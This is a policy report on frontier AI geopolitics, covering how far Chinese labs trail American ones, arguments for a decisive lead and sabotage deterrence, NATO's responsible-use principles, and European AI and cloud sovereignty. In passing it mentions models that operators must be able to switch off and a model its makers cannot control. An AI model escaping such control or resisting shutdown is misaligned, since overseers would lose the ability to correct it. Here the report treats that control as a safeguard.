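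Speeding up also doesn't widen a leader's lead if the laggard speeds up too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, dates Anthropic's doubling in pace to October 2025. A rival that was three months behind at that point and continued at Anthropic's old pace would have stayed three months behind until January 2026, because it would have been covering the progress Anthropic made before speeding up. After that, it would have fallen another half a month behind every month, leaving it about seven and a half months behind by October 2026.

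The measured lags mostly haven't widened. AISI puts the gap in hacking at six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026, and says it has broadly held since. Chinese labs must have sped up too, by using AI in their own research, by copying, or both.

Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply that when both sides speed up, the leader's advantage in capability can grow even if its lead in months stays the same. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 1.8 months on both sides instead of every 3.6, a leader three months ahead could complete tasks 3.2 times as long as its rival's, rather than 1.8 times.

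### Can the laggard copy its way back?

Aschenbrenner thought the labs' security was so poor that China could steal whatever it wanted, and he wanted the government to help secure them. So this step of the argument, that American secrets are safe, was something he hoped to make true. Anthropic evidently shares some of his worry, since it told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

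China's shortage of chips makes its short lag more surprising. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate from satellite images that one of China's largest AI data centres has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s (the range is 36,000 to 141,000), a widely used Nvidia chip. That is about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, and they expect the Chinese site to stay far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

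Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, credits three kinds of American help for keeping China close despite having so few chips: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The rented chips are a large part of this help. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of the data centre that Cottier and Bye studied.

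In November 2026, according to Parekh, Washington and the American labs moved to block China's use of smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. He depicts the American lead growing from three to six months to nine months, which would be a factor of 5.7 in task length. This is a forecast, and Chinese engineers have been good at working around such barriers, but it makes 2027 an unusually clear test. If the lag stays near three months without those chips and distillation, then a laggard can keep up mostly by its own efforts, and export controls achieve less than their supporters hope.

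Chips also matter after training because they limit how many copies of a model a country can run. If two countries have equally good models but one can run seven times as many copies, that country is stronger. An American advantage in the number of AI workers could last much longer than an advantage in their quality, and the lag figures don't measure this advantage in numbers.

### Could the leader make its advantage last?

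Even with a nine-month lead, the United States would have to deal with China's nuclear weapons before it could dictate terms. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence might make this possible by using better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, and swarms of tiny drones to destroy them. But the United States would have to build those sensors and drones, and factories take longer to build than software. Even if the Pentagon meets Hegseth's target of fielding new models within 30 days, installing them will use up a third of a three-month lead.

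A rival can also act before the leader achieves dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that saw its rival close to dominance would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and they advise against an American Manhattan Project for AI because it would invite such sabotage. Schmidt also takes the risk of losing to China seriously, having chaired the commission that warned in 2021 of China overtaking America in AI.

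The standoff depends on each side being able to see what the other is doing. Data centres are easy to find, and Cottier and Bye could tell from commercial images of cooling fans which buildings were running. But such images can't show how good the model inside is, so a rival might strike too late or, more dangerously, because of a false alarm. A leader could also spread its work over many sites. Sabotage may therefore not be a reliable deterrent, but the argument for a decisive lead assumes the leader will be left alone long enough to build things, and the leader can't count on that.

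The claim that a lead in frontier AI would be decisive is the weakest step in the argument. It requires either a lead of years or AI that can produce years' worth of industrial output in months. No one has a lead of years today, but such AI might come if the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues are right, which is a good reason not to dismiss the argument altogether.

### Does speed matter more than caution?

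Aschenbrenner valued a large lead partly because the leader could use some of it to work on safety. A country that is six months ahead can take two months for testing and still be ahead. On this view, a lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to slow down.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, disputes the premise that there is a race to AGI. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that the evidence of China racing for superintelligence is thin, and that talk of a race may create one. Americans who believe the talk may cut corners, and Chinese officials who see this may conclude that China must hurry too.

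Chinese labs are only a few months behind, whatever Beijing is aiming for, and even a company that only wants to sell a good chatbot could build something dangerous or powerful. This is a fair reason for the United States to want to stay ahead, but it does not show that it should skip tests. A month of testing sets a developer back by a factor of only about 1.2 in the length of tasks its models can complete, while a model that its makers can't control would probably harm their own side first.

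### What do the numbers mean for a state that only buys models?

A state with no frontier lab can have no lag, provided that an American company will sell it the latest model. If it lost access, it would have to fall back on the best open-weight model. On Raschka's figures, that would put it three months behind if it were willing to run a Chinese model and nearly six if it insisted on an American one. Those lags amount to factors of 1.8 and 3.1 respectively. The state would also need enough chips of its own to run the model. If companies stopped publishing new weights as well, it would fall behind by a factor of ten within a year.

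Slow purchasing also puts buyers behind the frontier, even without foreign pressure. A defence ministry that takes twelve months to approve a model is a factor of ten behind the frontier when its staff first use it, even if the model was the best in the world when the ministry chose it. Most buyers would gain more from approving models faster than from closing the three-month gap between the leading American and Chinese labs.

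The buyer also has to defend itself against everyone else who has these models. AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, because developers can restrict dangerous uses of closed models, while anyone can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. A hospital or power company in a country with no frontier lab has roughly four to seven months between the first closed model that can carry out a given attack and the first open-weight model that can do the same.

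## How do NATO and allied defence ministries describe frontier AI?

NATO describes AI mainly as software that its 32 members need to adopt quickly, use responsibly and share with one another. AGI does not appear in the public summaries of its AI strategies, in its digital strategy of January 2026 or in the declaration from its Ankara summit six months later. These texts also contain nothing like the White House's "race to achieve global dominance", though NATO does want to keep a technological edge over its adversaries.

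### The six principles of responsible use

NATO's defence ministers endorsed its first AI strategy in October 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the strategy, NATO put responsible use first among its four aims and faster adoption second, and its members committed themselves to six principles for military AI. If an army wanted to use a model that picks out vehicles in drone video, the principles would apply roughly like this:

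- Lawfulness: commanders must follow national and international law, including the law of war, whatever the model recommends.
- Responsibility and accountability: a person must answer for how the army uses the model, so an officer cannot blame a wrongful strike on the software.
- Explainability and traceability: the supplier must document sources and methods well enough for reviewers to check how the model reaches its answers.
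- Reliability: the army must define what the model is for and test it for that job throughout its life. Good results on tanks in summer fields would not clear it for use in snow.
- Governability: operators must be able to notice when the model misbehaves, and switch it off.
- Bias mitigation: developers must look for unintended bias in the model and its data, such as a tendency to mistake local farm lorries for army trucks.

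NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for AI that is "appropriately understandable", but it does not say what is appropriate, so governments can largely decide that for themselves.

Five of NATO's six principles closely follow those the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, and NATO added the sixth, lawfulness. According to *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian research institute ICDS, the alliance's unity on military AI depended on American leadership.

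Frontier models fit some of the principles badly. The reliability principle requires "explicit, well-defined use cases". A vehicle detector has these, but a single frontier model can translate a radio message, write code and draft a battle plan. Testers can realistically approve it only for particular jobs, and they have to test it again when the developer releases a new version. Explainability is harder still to achieve, since even the White House plan says that nobody fully understands how these models work internally.

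In October 2022 the ministers agreed to set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to turn the principles into practice. Each member country nominates one person, who may come from government, academia, business or civil society. NATO asked the board to write toolkits and a certification standard for responsible AI. The standard covers how a team builds and checks its AI, but does not set a score for the AI to reach. Project leaders inside NATO periodically assess their own compliance. National governments can choose whether to use the board's tools, so the board cannot stop a member from fielding a weapon.

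NATO also told the board not to raise "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". The wording resembles Hegseth's, although NATO's board was set up to write rules and his Barrier Removal Board to waive them. NATO's board first met in February 2023 to start work on the certification standard. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption*, which runs to July 2026, does not mention a finished standard.

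NATO revised its AI priorities in response to ChatGPT but kept its six principles. The strategy its leaders endorsed in July 2024 made generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, a top priority, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). NATO called it "vital" to use such technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible". It asked members for measurable steps on AI through its defence planning process, which sets targets for each country's forces. It also raised newer concerns, including a shortage of good public training data and AI's energy use.

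In its revised strategy, NATO promises an alliance-wide system for testing AI, built on test centres affiliated with its accelerator for defence start-ups. This system was mostly a plan in 2024. The accelerator already had 182 affiliated centres in 28 countries, but NATO wrote that it needed to better understand which testers, safety bodies and certifiers existed and how mature they were.

### What does interoperability require of AI?

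Suppose a Dutch drone films a convoy, a German model identifies the vehicles, and a British officer decides whether a Polish battery should fire. The four forces need data in formats they can all read, compatible software versions, and common rules about who may approve the model's output. They also need to trust one another's tests.

The data problem is older than frontier AI. Link 16, NATO's secure standard for sharing battlefield data, mostly carries finished conclusions. *NATO’s digital arsenal*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), explains that a radar system must turn its raw echoes into confirmed targets before sharing them, and discards echoes nobody can identify. This wastes a lot of information. Suppose three radar operators each judge a faint echo 70% likely to be an aircraft, but report only what is at least 90% certain. None of them would report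 it. If they pooled their echoes, the probability would be about 93%, assuming that their errors are independent and that an aircraft was as likely as not to begin with.

Ukraine's command system, Delta, pools raw data, from drone footage to intercepted signals. European armed forces mostly can't do this across borders, and often the army, navy and air force of a single country use systems that barely communicate with each other. In its digital strategy, NATO calls for standard labels on data and common controls over who may see it.

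Labelling gets harder once AI has processed the data. Major General Paul Lynch, a British officer who is one of NATO's senior intelligence officials, told a conference in May 2026 that he wants allies to know whose model produced a result, what data the developer trained it on, and what confidence threshold the users chose (Wentling, 2026, *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*). An analyst who receives a map of 40 enemy tanks needs to know whether the model marked every object it rated at least 60% likely to be a tank or only those it rated at least 95% likely. The two thresholds could produce very different maps from the same photographs.

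NATO leaders endorsed the Rapid Adoption Action Plan in June 2025. It includes NATO standards of approval so that one country can rely on another's tests. Without that trust, all 32 countries might test the same model separately. The plan also aims to get new products into the armed forces within 24 months at most.

A 24-month limit is ambitious for a defence ministry buying drones, but very slow for frontier AI. If the trend that METR measured continues, the length of task that the best models can complete will grow about a hundredfold in that time. The limit covers all kinds of technology, and a ministry could update a model on an approved network much faster. Even so, an American unit that changes its model every month, as Hegseth wants, may soon be working beside an ally whose version is a year or two older. The two models could give conflicting assessments of the same convoy, and officers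 would have to decide which to trust.

Approval rules can cause delays even when the software works. Lynch said that NATO members currently share commercial intelligence through exceptions and workarounds, and he called for new rules on classification and what may be released to whom. Governments would also have to agree on who checks the model's output before anyone acts on it. If British rules require an officer to confirm each target and another country's rules allow the software to send targets straight to the battery, the joint force has to choose which rule to follow.

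Lynch proposed one common AI model and interface for the whole alliance. This would remove most problems with versions and thresholds, but a flaw in the model would affect every member at once. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with NATO's stated wish to reduce vendor lock-in, or dependence on a supplier that is difficult to leave. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* describes a similar tension between NATO, which prioritises interoperability, and the EU, which prioritises sovereignty.

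### What did the leaders promise at Ankara?

By 2026 NATO was putting more weight on adopting AI quickly. In the January digital strategy, it commits to promoting and accelerating the wide use of AI "with consideration for" the six principles. This is weaker than the 2021 commitment, in which members promised to ensure that their AI would be "in accordance with" them. NATO has kept the policy but changed its emphasis, since the strategy still refers elsewhere to "adhering to principles of responsible use". However, the strategy's sample measures of success include gains in effectiveness from AI but not how well people follow the principles. A NATO web page updated in November 2026 lists faster adoption as the first aim of its AI strategies and responsible use as the second, the reverse of the order in the strategies themselves.

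The NATO leaders' Ankara declaration of 8 July 2026 has one sentence on AI, at the end of a paragraph on keeping the alliance's combat advantage: "We are developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models." A warfighting cloud is a shared network of computers and software on which forces can store, process and exchange military data.

The leaders did not say which models they meant, who would supply them, or when and for what purpose the armed forces would use them. They did not mention responsible use, human control or China, though they called Russia a "long-term threat". The declaration has only six paragraphs, and the principles remain NATO policy, so the omission of responsible use is weak evidence that the leaders no longer care about it.

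The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* describes how Washington in June blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's most cyber-capable models, then lifted the ban about a week before the summit. NATO has been silent on suppliers, and its own list of the summit's key announcements left out both the cloud and the AI models. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, said that allies avoid formally discussing topics on which they lack consensus. An American commentator in the Atlantic Council's *Eleven takeaways from the NATO Summit in Ankara* warned that agreement on the cloud and AI models "may be harder to reach" than on the industrial plans that leaders had announced.

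NATO was using frontier models before that agreement. It has used up to 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a month from OpenAI's cybersecurity models, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026). Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026) reported that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in an exercise that November. NATO may take longer to adopt cloud technology. Hill's *Nato struggle to keep up with allies’ cloud adoption* (2026) reported a Romanian commander's view that NATO is behind some of its members in using it.

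The best account of what NATO's advisers expect from AI is *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a study that the Atlantic Council carried out with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. Kunertova expects AI to matter most in helping commanders make decisions from large amounts of data and in letting drones and other machines operate with less supervision. She calls Russia the most direct threat and China a strategic competitor. She sees both as reasons for NATO to use AI, but advises judging it by military objectives and not by "abstract benchmarks".

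Kunertova also imagines a future in which hype drives strategy and countries race for "phantom AI advantages" that make the world less stable. Aschenbrenner had nearly the opposite worry, that governments would underestimate AI. The study is advice, not NATO policy, but the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office seems unlikely to sponsor that scenario.

ICDS, an Estonian think tank, argues that Washington has "cast aside" many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy, while Europeans do not see speed as an end in itself. The point about Europeans is fair, but it makes the allies sound more patient than they are. They agreed to the wording "as soon as possible" in 2024 and "promoted and accelerated" in 2026, and ICDS itself wants Europe to deploy military AI faster.

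### What do national defence ministries say?

The main texts from five allies, which did not need American approval, show what each government wants from AI and which adversaries it expects to face.

| Country | Main texts | What AI is mainly for | Main adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Strategic Defence Review (2025), letter to defence staff (2026) | Joining people, weapons and data into one force that innovates quickly | Russia first, then China |
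| France | National Strategic Review (2025), mission of the defence AI agency (2024) | Weapons and intelligence analysis under French control | Russia |
| Germany | National Security Strategy and paper on software-defined defence (2023) | Upgrading equipment through software | Russia, with China as a rival and partner |
| Netherlands | Defence white paper (2024) | Getting more from a small force | Russia |
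| Canada | Defence policy and military AI strategy (2024) | An "AI-enabled" ministry and armed forces by 2030 | Russia and China, especially in the Arctic |

France has gone furthest in building its own organisation. Its defence AI agency, AMIAD, develops AI inside the ministry so the armed forces do not have to give their most sensitive data to outside companies. In the 2025 review, French officials also warned that a major war could break out in Europe by 2030. That leaves little time to wait for a technology that may or may not arrive in the 2030s.

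German officials have approached AI largely through software-defined defence, the idea that an army should be able to improve a tank or an aircraft by changing its code. NATO has since adopted the idea in its digital strategy. It suits AI well because armies can't easily install new AI models in vehicles whose software is hard to update.

The Dutch government promotes responsible military use of AI through diplomacy. In February 2023 it hosted the first international summit on the subject in The Hague with South Korea. The State Department launched an American declaration on responsible military use there, another sign of how close the two sides were then. Dutch ministers also want more AI and unmanned systems, partly because their armed forces struggle to find enough people.

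AGI matters little to the French, German, Dutch and Canadian plans. A country could have better intelligence analysis, upgradable tanks or an AI-enabled ministry with existing models. Russia is at the top of the list of threats, which also gives these countries less reason to watch the frontier closely. A government that worries mainly about China has some reason to do so, because Chinese labs are so close behind the American ones. Russia is not a serious competitor in building frontier models. An ally preparing to fight Russia needs AI that works in the field before the Russians have something better, and last year's model may be good enough for that.

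### Why does Britain stand apart?

British officials write about AI more as the American documents do. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 calls forecasts of AGI "uncertain but shortening". The phrase is cautious, but it implies that military planners may have to deal with AGI. The American committee on AGI, which Congress ordered six months later, has a similar purpose.

The rest of the review is about using AI in the armed forces. The House of Lords Library describes its central proposal as an "integrated force" that combines people, conventional equipment, autonomous systems and AI. Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) quotes the review's aim of winning "through constant innovation at wartime pace" by 2035. The government accepted all 62 recommendations, and the defence secretary justified the cost by pointing to threats from "nuclear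 powers like Russia and China", according to the BBC's *Defence plan will ensure UK is ready for war, minister says*.

A year later, in June 2026, the UK defence secretary and the Ministry of Defence's senior leaders took a more urgent tone in a letter to all defence personnel, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). They wrote that AI models had gone from basic tasks to "surpassing PhD-level intelligence" in a few years, and that capabilities were doubling every four months. They also wrote that some people expect AI to do weeks of a software engineer's work in hours by the end of 2027. In its 2022 Defence AI Strategy, the ministry had defined AI as "a family of general-purpose technologies", which covers a simple image classifier as well as a frontier model.

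The letter's numbers are close to METR's if they refer to the length of tasks that AI can complete. On METR's trend, the best public models would be able to complete tasks of around 330 hours, or about eight working weeks, by the end of 2027. The ministry was less careful in applying the doubling to "capabilities" in general, because being able to complete software tasks that are twice as long doesn't make a model twice as good at other tasks, such as finding submarines.

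The UK Ministry of Defence says the letter was meant to stress the importance of adopting and exploiting AI "faster than our adversaries". Hegseth would agree with that. But the letter is about a race to use AI, and British ministers have not proposed a Manhattan Project to build AGI.

Britain probably pays more attention to frontier AI because its officials see more of it. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and The Next Web names Britain as one of the few countries that could evaluate Anthropic's Mythos when other European governments were still asking for access. A defence ministry that can ask colleagues about the newest models will find it harder to dismiss AGI as science fiction.

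## What do European governments mean by AI sovereignty?

In June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to withdraw its best models from customers, and Britain's ability to test frontier models did not protect it. European politicians usually respond to such problems by calling for sovereignty, but they mean quite different things by it.

The European Commission defines technological sovereignty as Europe's ability to "develop, control and scale" critical technologies while reducing its dependence on outsiders. This is more than AI sovereignty strictly requires, since a ministry can achieve AI sovereignty by running a foreign open-weight model on its own servers. *Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty* (Ballesteros, Laux and Lundblad, 2026) defines sovereignty less strictly, as the ability to make meaningful choices about technology without getting locked in. By this definition,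 a government could buy all its technology from American companies and still be sovereign, as long as it could realistically switch.

### Who controls each layer?

An AI service rests on several layers, and a country can control one without controlling the others.

| Layer | What control would mean | Who holds it now | Foreign law that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Making AI chips in Europe, or having suppliers that no foreign government can block | American designers and East Asian factories | US export controls, including on foreign goods made with American technology |
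| Data centres | Having enough buildings, power and servers in Europe | A mix of European and American owners | Mainly through the owner's home country |
| Cloud operator | The company that runs the servers answers only to European authorities | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with over 70% of the European market | US sanctions and the Cloud Act |
| Model | Holding the weights, with the right to run and change them | American labs for the best models, Mistral for the best-known European ones | US export controls |
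| Data | Deciding who may read it, copy it or train on it | European owners, who often keep it with American companies | The Cloud Act |

The Cloud Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when the servers are abroad. A French hospital that keeps its records with Microsoft in Paris therefore has its data in Europe but not fully under European control. European companies' share of the cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, according to the explanation attached to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

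Europe's dependence on American models is much more urgent than its dependence on American chips, because governments would have almost no time to prepare for the loss of a model. If Washington blocked AI chip sales to Europe, the chips already in European data centres would keep working for years, but if it ordered an American lab to cut off a model, users could lose access the same day.

Europe has one important choke point of its own. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so American chip designers depend on it too. But ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government some say over where they go.

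Brookings (2026), an American think tank, also counts minerals, energy, networks and skilled people as layers, and recommends "managed interdependence" instead of full control. In practice, a government would identify which suppliers it depends on and for what, then find second suppliers for its worst dependencies.

### Three policies with one name

Some politicians who call for AI sovereignty want a European frontier model. That requires a lab, a lot of compute and enough money to keep up as frontier models improve.

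Others want guaranteed access to American models. This would give Europeans the best AI for much less money, but it is an odd kind of sovereignty because it depends on a promise from Washington. *Bolted to the Floor, Not Written in the Clouds*, published by Truth on the Market, argues that Europe should remove legal barriers and build serious computing capacity to gain leverage in negotiations over access. If American labs came to rely on data centres in Europe, Washington would lose more by cutting off access and so have more reason to keep its promise.

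The most modest policy keeps only the most sensitive uses on systems under European control. A defence ministry might translate intercepted radio messages with a European model on its own servers, but let its press office use an American chatbot. The ministry would have to accept a weaker model for the secret work, but losing access to the American one would be only an inconvenience.

A government can pursue all three policies, but they conflict. Excluding American suppliers from public contracts makes it harder to ask Washington for favours. If access to American models were secure, few companies would pay for a worse European one.

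### The plans of 2025

On 19 March 2025 the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published a white paper on European defence. It named AI, together with quantum technology, cyber and electronic warfare, as one of seven areas in which European forces most needed new capabilities. The Commission proposed €150 billion of defence loans on the same day. Under the rules that governments adopted in May, a supplier of AI systems bought with these loans must be able to change the systems' design without restrictions from a country outside the scheme. This is a fairly strict test of sovereignty, and it would be hard to meet with a weapon built around a closed American model, since only the American developer can change the model.

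The AI Continent Action Plan followed in April 2025. It covered computing infrastructure, data, skills, the development and adoption of AI, and simpler regulation. Its most concrete promise was to expand computing capacity. The Commission wanted up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, in addition to smaller publicly supported centres called AI factories. It also wanted to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

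The action plan was mainly about catching up economically, and the defence white paper was about Russia. Neither treated the United States as the main danger. By the summer of 2026, the Commission was more direct about the EU's weakness. In a later action plan on cybersecurity and AI, published on 7 July, it acknowledged that companies mostly develop frontier capabilities outside the EU and often use opaque processes to decide who gets access, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*.

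### The package of June 2026

The European Commission's Technological Sovereignty Package of 3 June 2026 contains two proposed laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, plus a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in the energy sector. The Commission published it nine days before the US government restricted Anthropic's models, so it was not a response to those restrictions.

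The first Chips Act of 2023 aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. The share is still around 10%, according to Brussels Signal's *EU moves to lock US tech giants out of sensitive cloud market* (2026). The new act would go further by supporting a European factory for chips of 3 nanometres and below, the generations that the best AI chips use. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began making 3-nanometre chips in volume at the end of 2022. H/Advisors' *Special review* (2026) puts the cost of the European factory at €30 billion. Pilot production could start between 2030 and 2033, so even a successful factory would not reduce Europe's dependence on foreign AI chips this decade.

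The Cloud and AI Development Act repeats the 2025 aim of tripling data-centre capacity in five to seven years, so the deadline has moved back by more than a year. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, puts current EU capacity at about 12 gigawatts and gives an expected range of 32 to 60 gigawatts. Tripling would bring capacity to 36 gigawatts, near the bottom of that range. The target is for capacity located in the EU, so a new Amazon data centre in Spain would probably count. More capacity would help European AI developers, but it would not necessarily give Europe more control.

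For those who want a European frontier model, the act would also let the Commission recognise "frontier AI priority projects" and support them with computing time. The act does not cover access to foreign models, which is what Europeans lost in June. Even a ministry with a fully sovereign cloud would still have lost access to Anthropic's models.

### Four levels of cloud sovereignty

Most of the act's rules on sovereignty concern public bodies that buy cloud services. Each government would assess how much harm a cut-off or foreign snooping could do to each of its activities, then choose a level of protection. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* sets out the four levels:

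- Level 1: the provider uses infrastructure in the EU. Every public body would have to buy at least this, and providers could assess themselves.
- Level 2: the provider shows that it is independent of countries outside the EU. From this level up, auditors check the claims.
- Level 3: the provider also meets tests of European ownership, control and staffing. The Commission could admit companies from outside countries that it trusts.
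- Level 4: the provider has full control of its supply chain, with no interference from outside the EU. This level is for the most critical uses, including defence, which make up roughly 1% of public-sector data.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained the purpose by saying, "We want to be sure nobody has a kill switch." She conceded that American companies would struggle to reach the highest levels because of the Cloud Act. But Meyers (2026), in *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*, expects the United States to be among the trusted countries. If he is right, level 3 would be open to the companies the rules are supposed to guard against.

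Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet the strictest rules, a strong European sovereignty standard, and the other 90% would be open to all suppliers, according to Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Meyers reports the Commission's estimate that governments would exclude non-EU providers from 1% to 10% of their cloud contracts, depending on how they apply the law.

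By his figures, EU governments have agreements worth at least €10.8 billion with the big American cloud companies. Moving 10% of that to European suppliers would shift about €1.1 billion, and moving 1% would shift about €110 million. Europe's whole cloud market should reach €200 billion by 2028. Reserving such a small share of it for European suppliers could still protect a country's most important secrets, but it won't create a rival to Amazon.

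Full control is also very hard to buy. When the Commission recently sought sovereign cloud services for its own use, it found no European company that could entirely avoid foreign-controlled hardware. The act relaxes the hardware requirement, but for the most sensitive contracts it would still forbid foreign control over the development of any software component. Meyers doubts that European providers could promise this without a lot of work, and governments may be able to avoid the rules by claiming that the cost would be disproportionate.

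### Who will pay?

The package comes with an estimate of €422 billion in investment over about a decade: €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centres, €100 billion for cloud and AI projects including the gigafactories, and €2 billion for open-source software. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that these are mostly targets for money to be mobilised, not a budget. The Commission expects most of the data-centre money to come from private companies.

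The Commission has not decided how to finance the rest. It has suggested a new European fund that would buy shares in technology companies and infrastructure, possibly with some borrowing, and has promised to consult governments and the European Investment Bank first. It argues that Europe lacks risk capital, citing the EU's 5% share of global venture capital funds raised, compared with 52% for the United States.

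The gigafactory plan has moved fastest. In late July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven sites with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each, as Global Times' *Europe’s AI ‘awakening moment’* (2026) reports. It offered €10 billion of public money and hoped to attract another €20 billion. For seven sites with 100,000 chips each, the combined €30 billion would come to about €43,000 per chip, which looks tight because it also has to cover buildings, networks and power connections. The Commission wants the sites to be "immune to foreign interference", but their operators will almost certainly have to buy most of their chips from American designers.

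Both acts are still proposals that the European Parliament and the member governments can amend. In September, *Exit Strategy*, by Verdi, Colville and Wierzbicka, was still setting out how to strengthen them. The cloud rules probably won't take full effect for years.

### France buys from Mistral

France has acted without waiting for the EU. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company and the EU's strongest AI developer. The agreement gives all the armed services, and several public research bodies that work with the ministry, access to Mistral's models and software. The models run on French-controlled infrastructure, and AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, oversees the work.

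Using Mistral's models for French military work is a good example of keeping sensitive uses of AI at home. Mistral can adapt a model to French military terminology or to a particular sensor, the data can stay on French servers, and no American official can switch the model off. Mistral still depends on Nvidia for chips, but losing that supply would take longer to have an effect.

Mistral's models lag behind the American ones. This may hardly matter for summarising reports or searching manuals, but it could matter a lot in cyber defence, because attackers may well be using better models. So France will probably still want access to American models for some work, even with a national supplier under contract.

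### Is the package too feeble?

The competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble", according to Nolan. Caffarra heads EuroStack, a group of European technology companies and executives that wants governments to buy more European technology. EuroStack's *EC's Tech Sovereignty Package* says the Commission weakened its own draft in the final week, under pressure from the American government, American cloud companies and some EU members. The final text has no general preference for European suppliers, leaves national governments to decide which level each use needs, and replaces a duty to put open-source software first with a duty to "encourage" it.

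CEPA's *Code War* reports that American technology companies had the opposite complaint, calling the package protectionist. Objections from both sides help explain why the text is so cautious.

Meyers offers a better defence, which is that European companies rely heavily on American software and many European alternatives are worse or more expensive. A broad rule to buy European would help the sellers but hurt the hospitals and tax offices that had to use their products. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* adds that providers sheltered from foreign competition may never become competitive. It makes sense to start with public contracts for one product, where the security case is strongest. EuroStack itself concedes that steering some public demand to European suppliers would not have made a massive difference in value, and that private capital matters more.

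Caffarra's criticism of the Commission's claims for the package is better supported. The Commission promised a "rapid shift" to an assertive policy, but a rule that leaves at least 90% of government cloud contracts open to everyone does not deliver that shift.

### Should Europe choose its dependences?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026) for selective sovereignty, in which Europe would choose the areas where control matters most. She considers total technological sovereignty an illusion, but she also rejects resignation to being America's vassal.

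Meyers reaches a similar view from economics. He argues that every country, including the United States, depends on others for some technology. But the dependence between Europe and the United States runs mostly one way, so a hostile administration in Washington has little to fear from Europe. He thinks Europe should put less effort into copying American services and more into making technology that other countries can't do without, as ASML already does.

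A selective policy is sensible, but it leaves open the hardest choice, which is what to select. If Europe selects chipmaking machines and industrial software but leaves out frontier models, it remains exposed to the kind of cut-off that happened in June. It would then have to threaten to withhold something in return, and 27 governments would have to agree to carry out the threat. Someone would also have to make the selection, and each government is likely to consider its own companies strategic.

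### Could middle powers pool their resources?

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), by Douglas Rediker, starts from the fact that no single European country can match American spending on AI. Its "middle powers" are countries such as Japan, South Korea and the larger European states. Rediker wants them to share what needs scale, keep control of how they apply AI, and promise to buy from one another.

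Rediker calls the goal "modular sovereignty", according to Huxiu's Chinese summary of his article. A country would keep an alternative at each critical layer and accept dependence elsewhere. Rediker thinks these countries have their best chance in AI for hospitals, power grids, ports and defence, where reliability and private operating data matter more than having the most capable model. The customers would be governments and other public bodies, which buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year in the EU. Rediker compares binding commitments to buy to the early orders that helped launch Airbus.

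Private investors put $286 billion into American AI in 2025. The Commission's €422 billion is roughly $49 billion a year, including chip factories. Pooling resources would narrow this gap but not close it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has proposed sharing compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help advance such cooperation.

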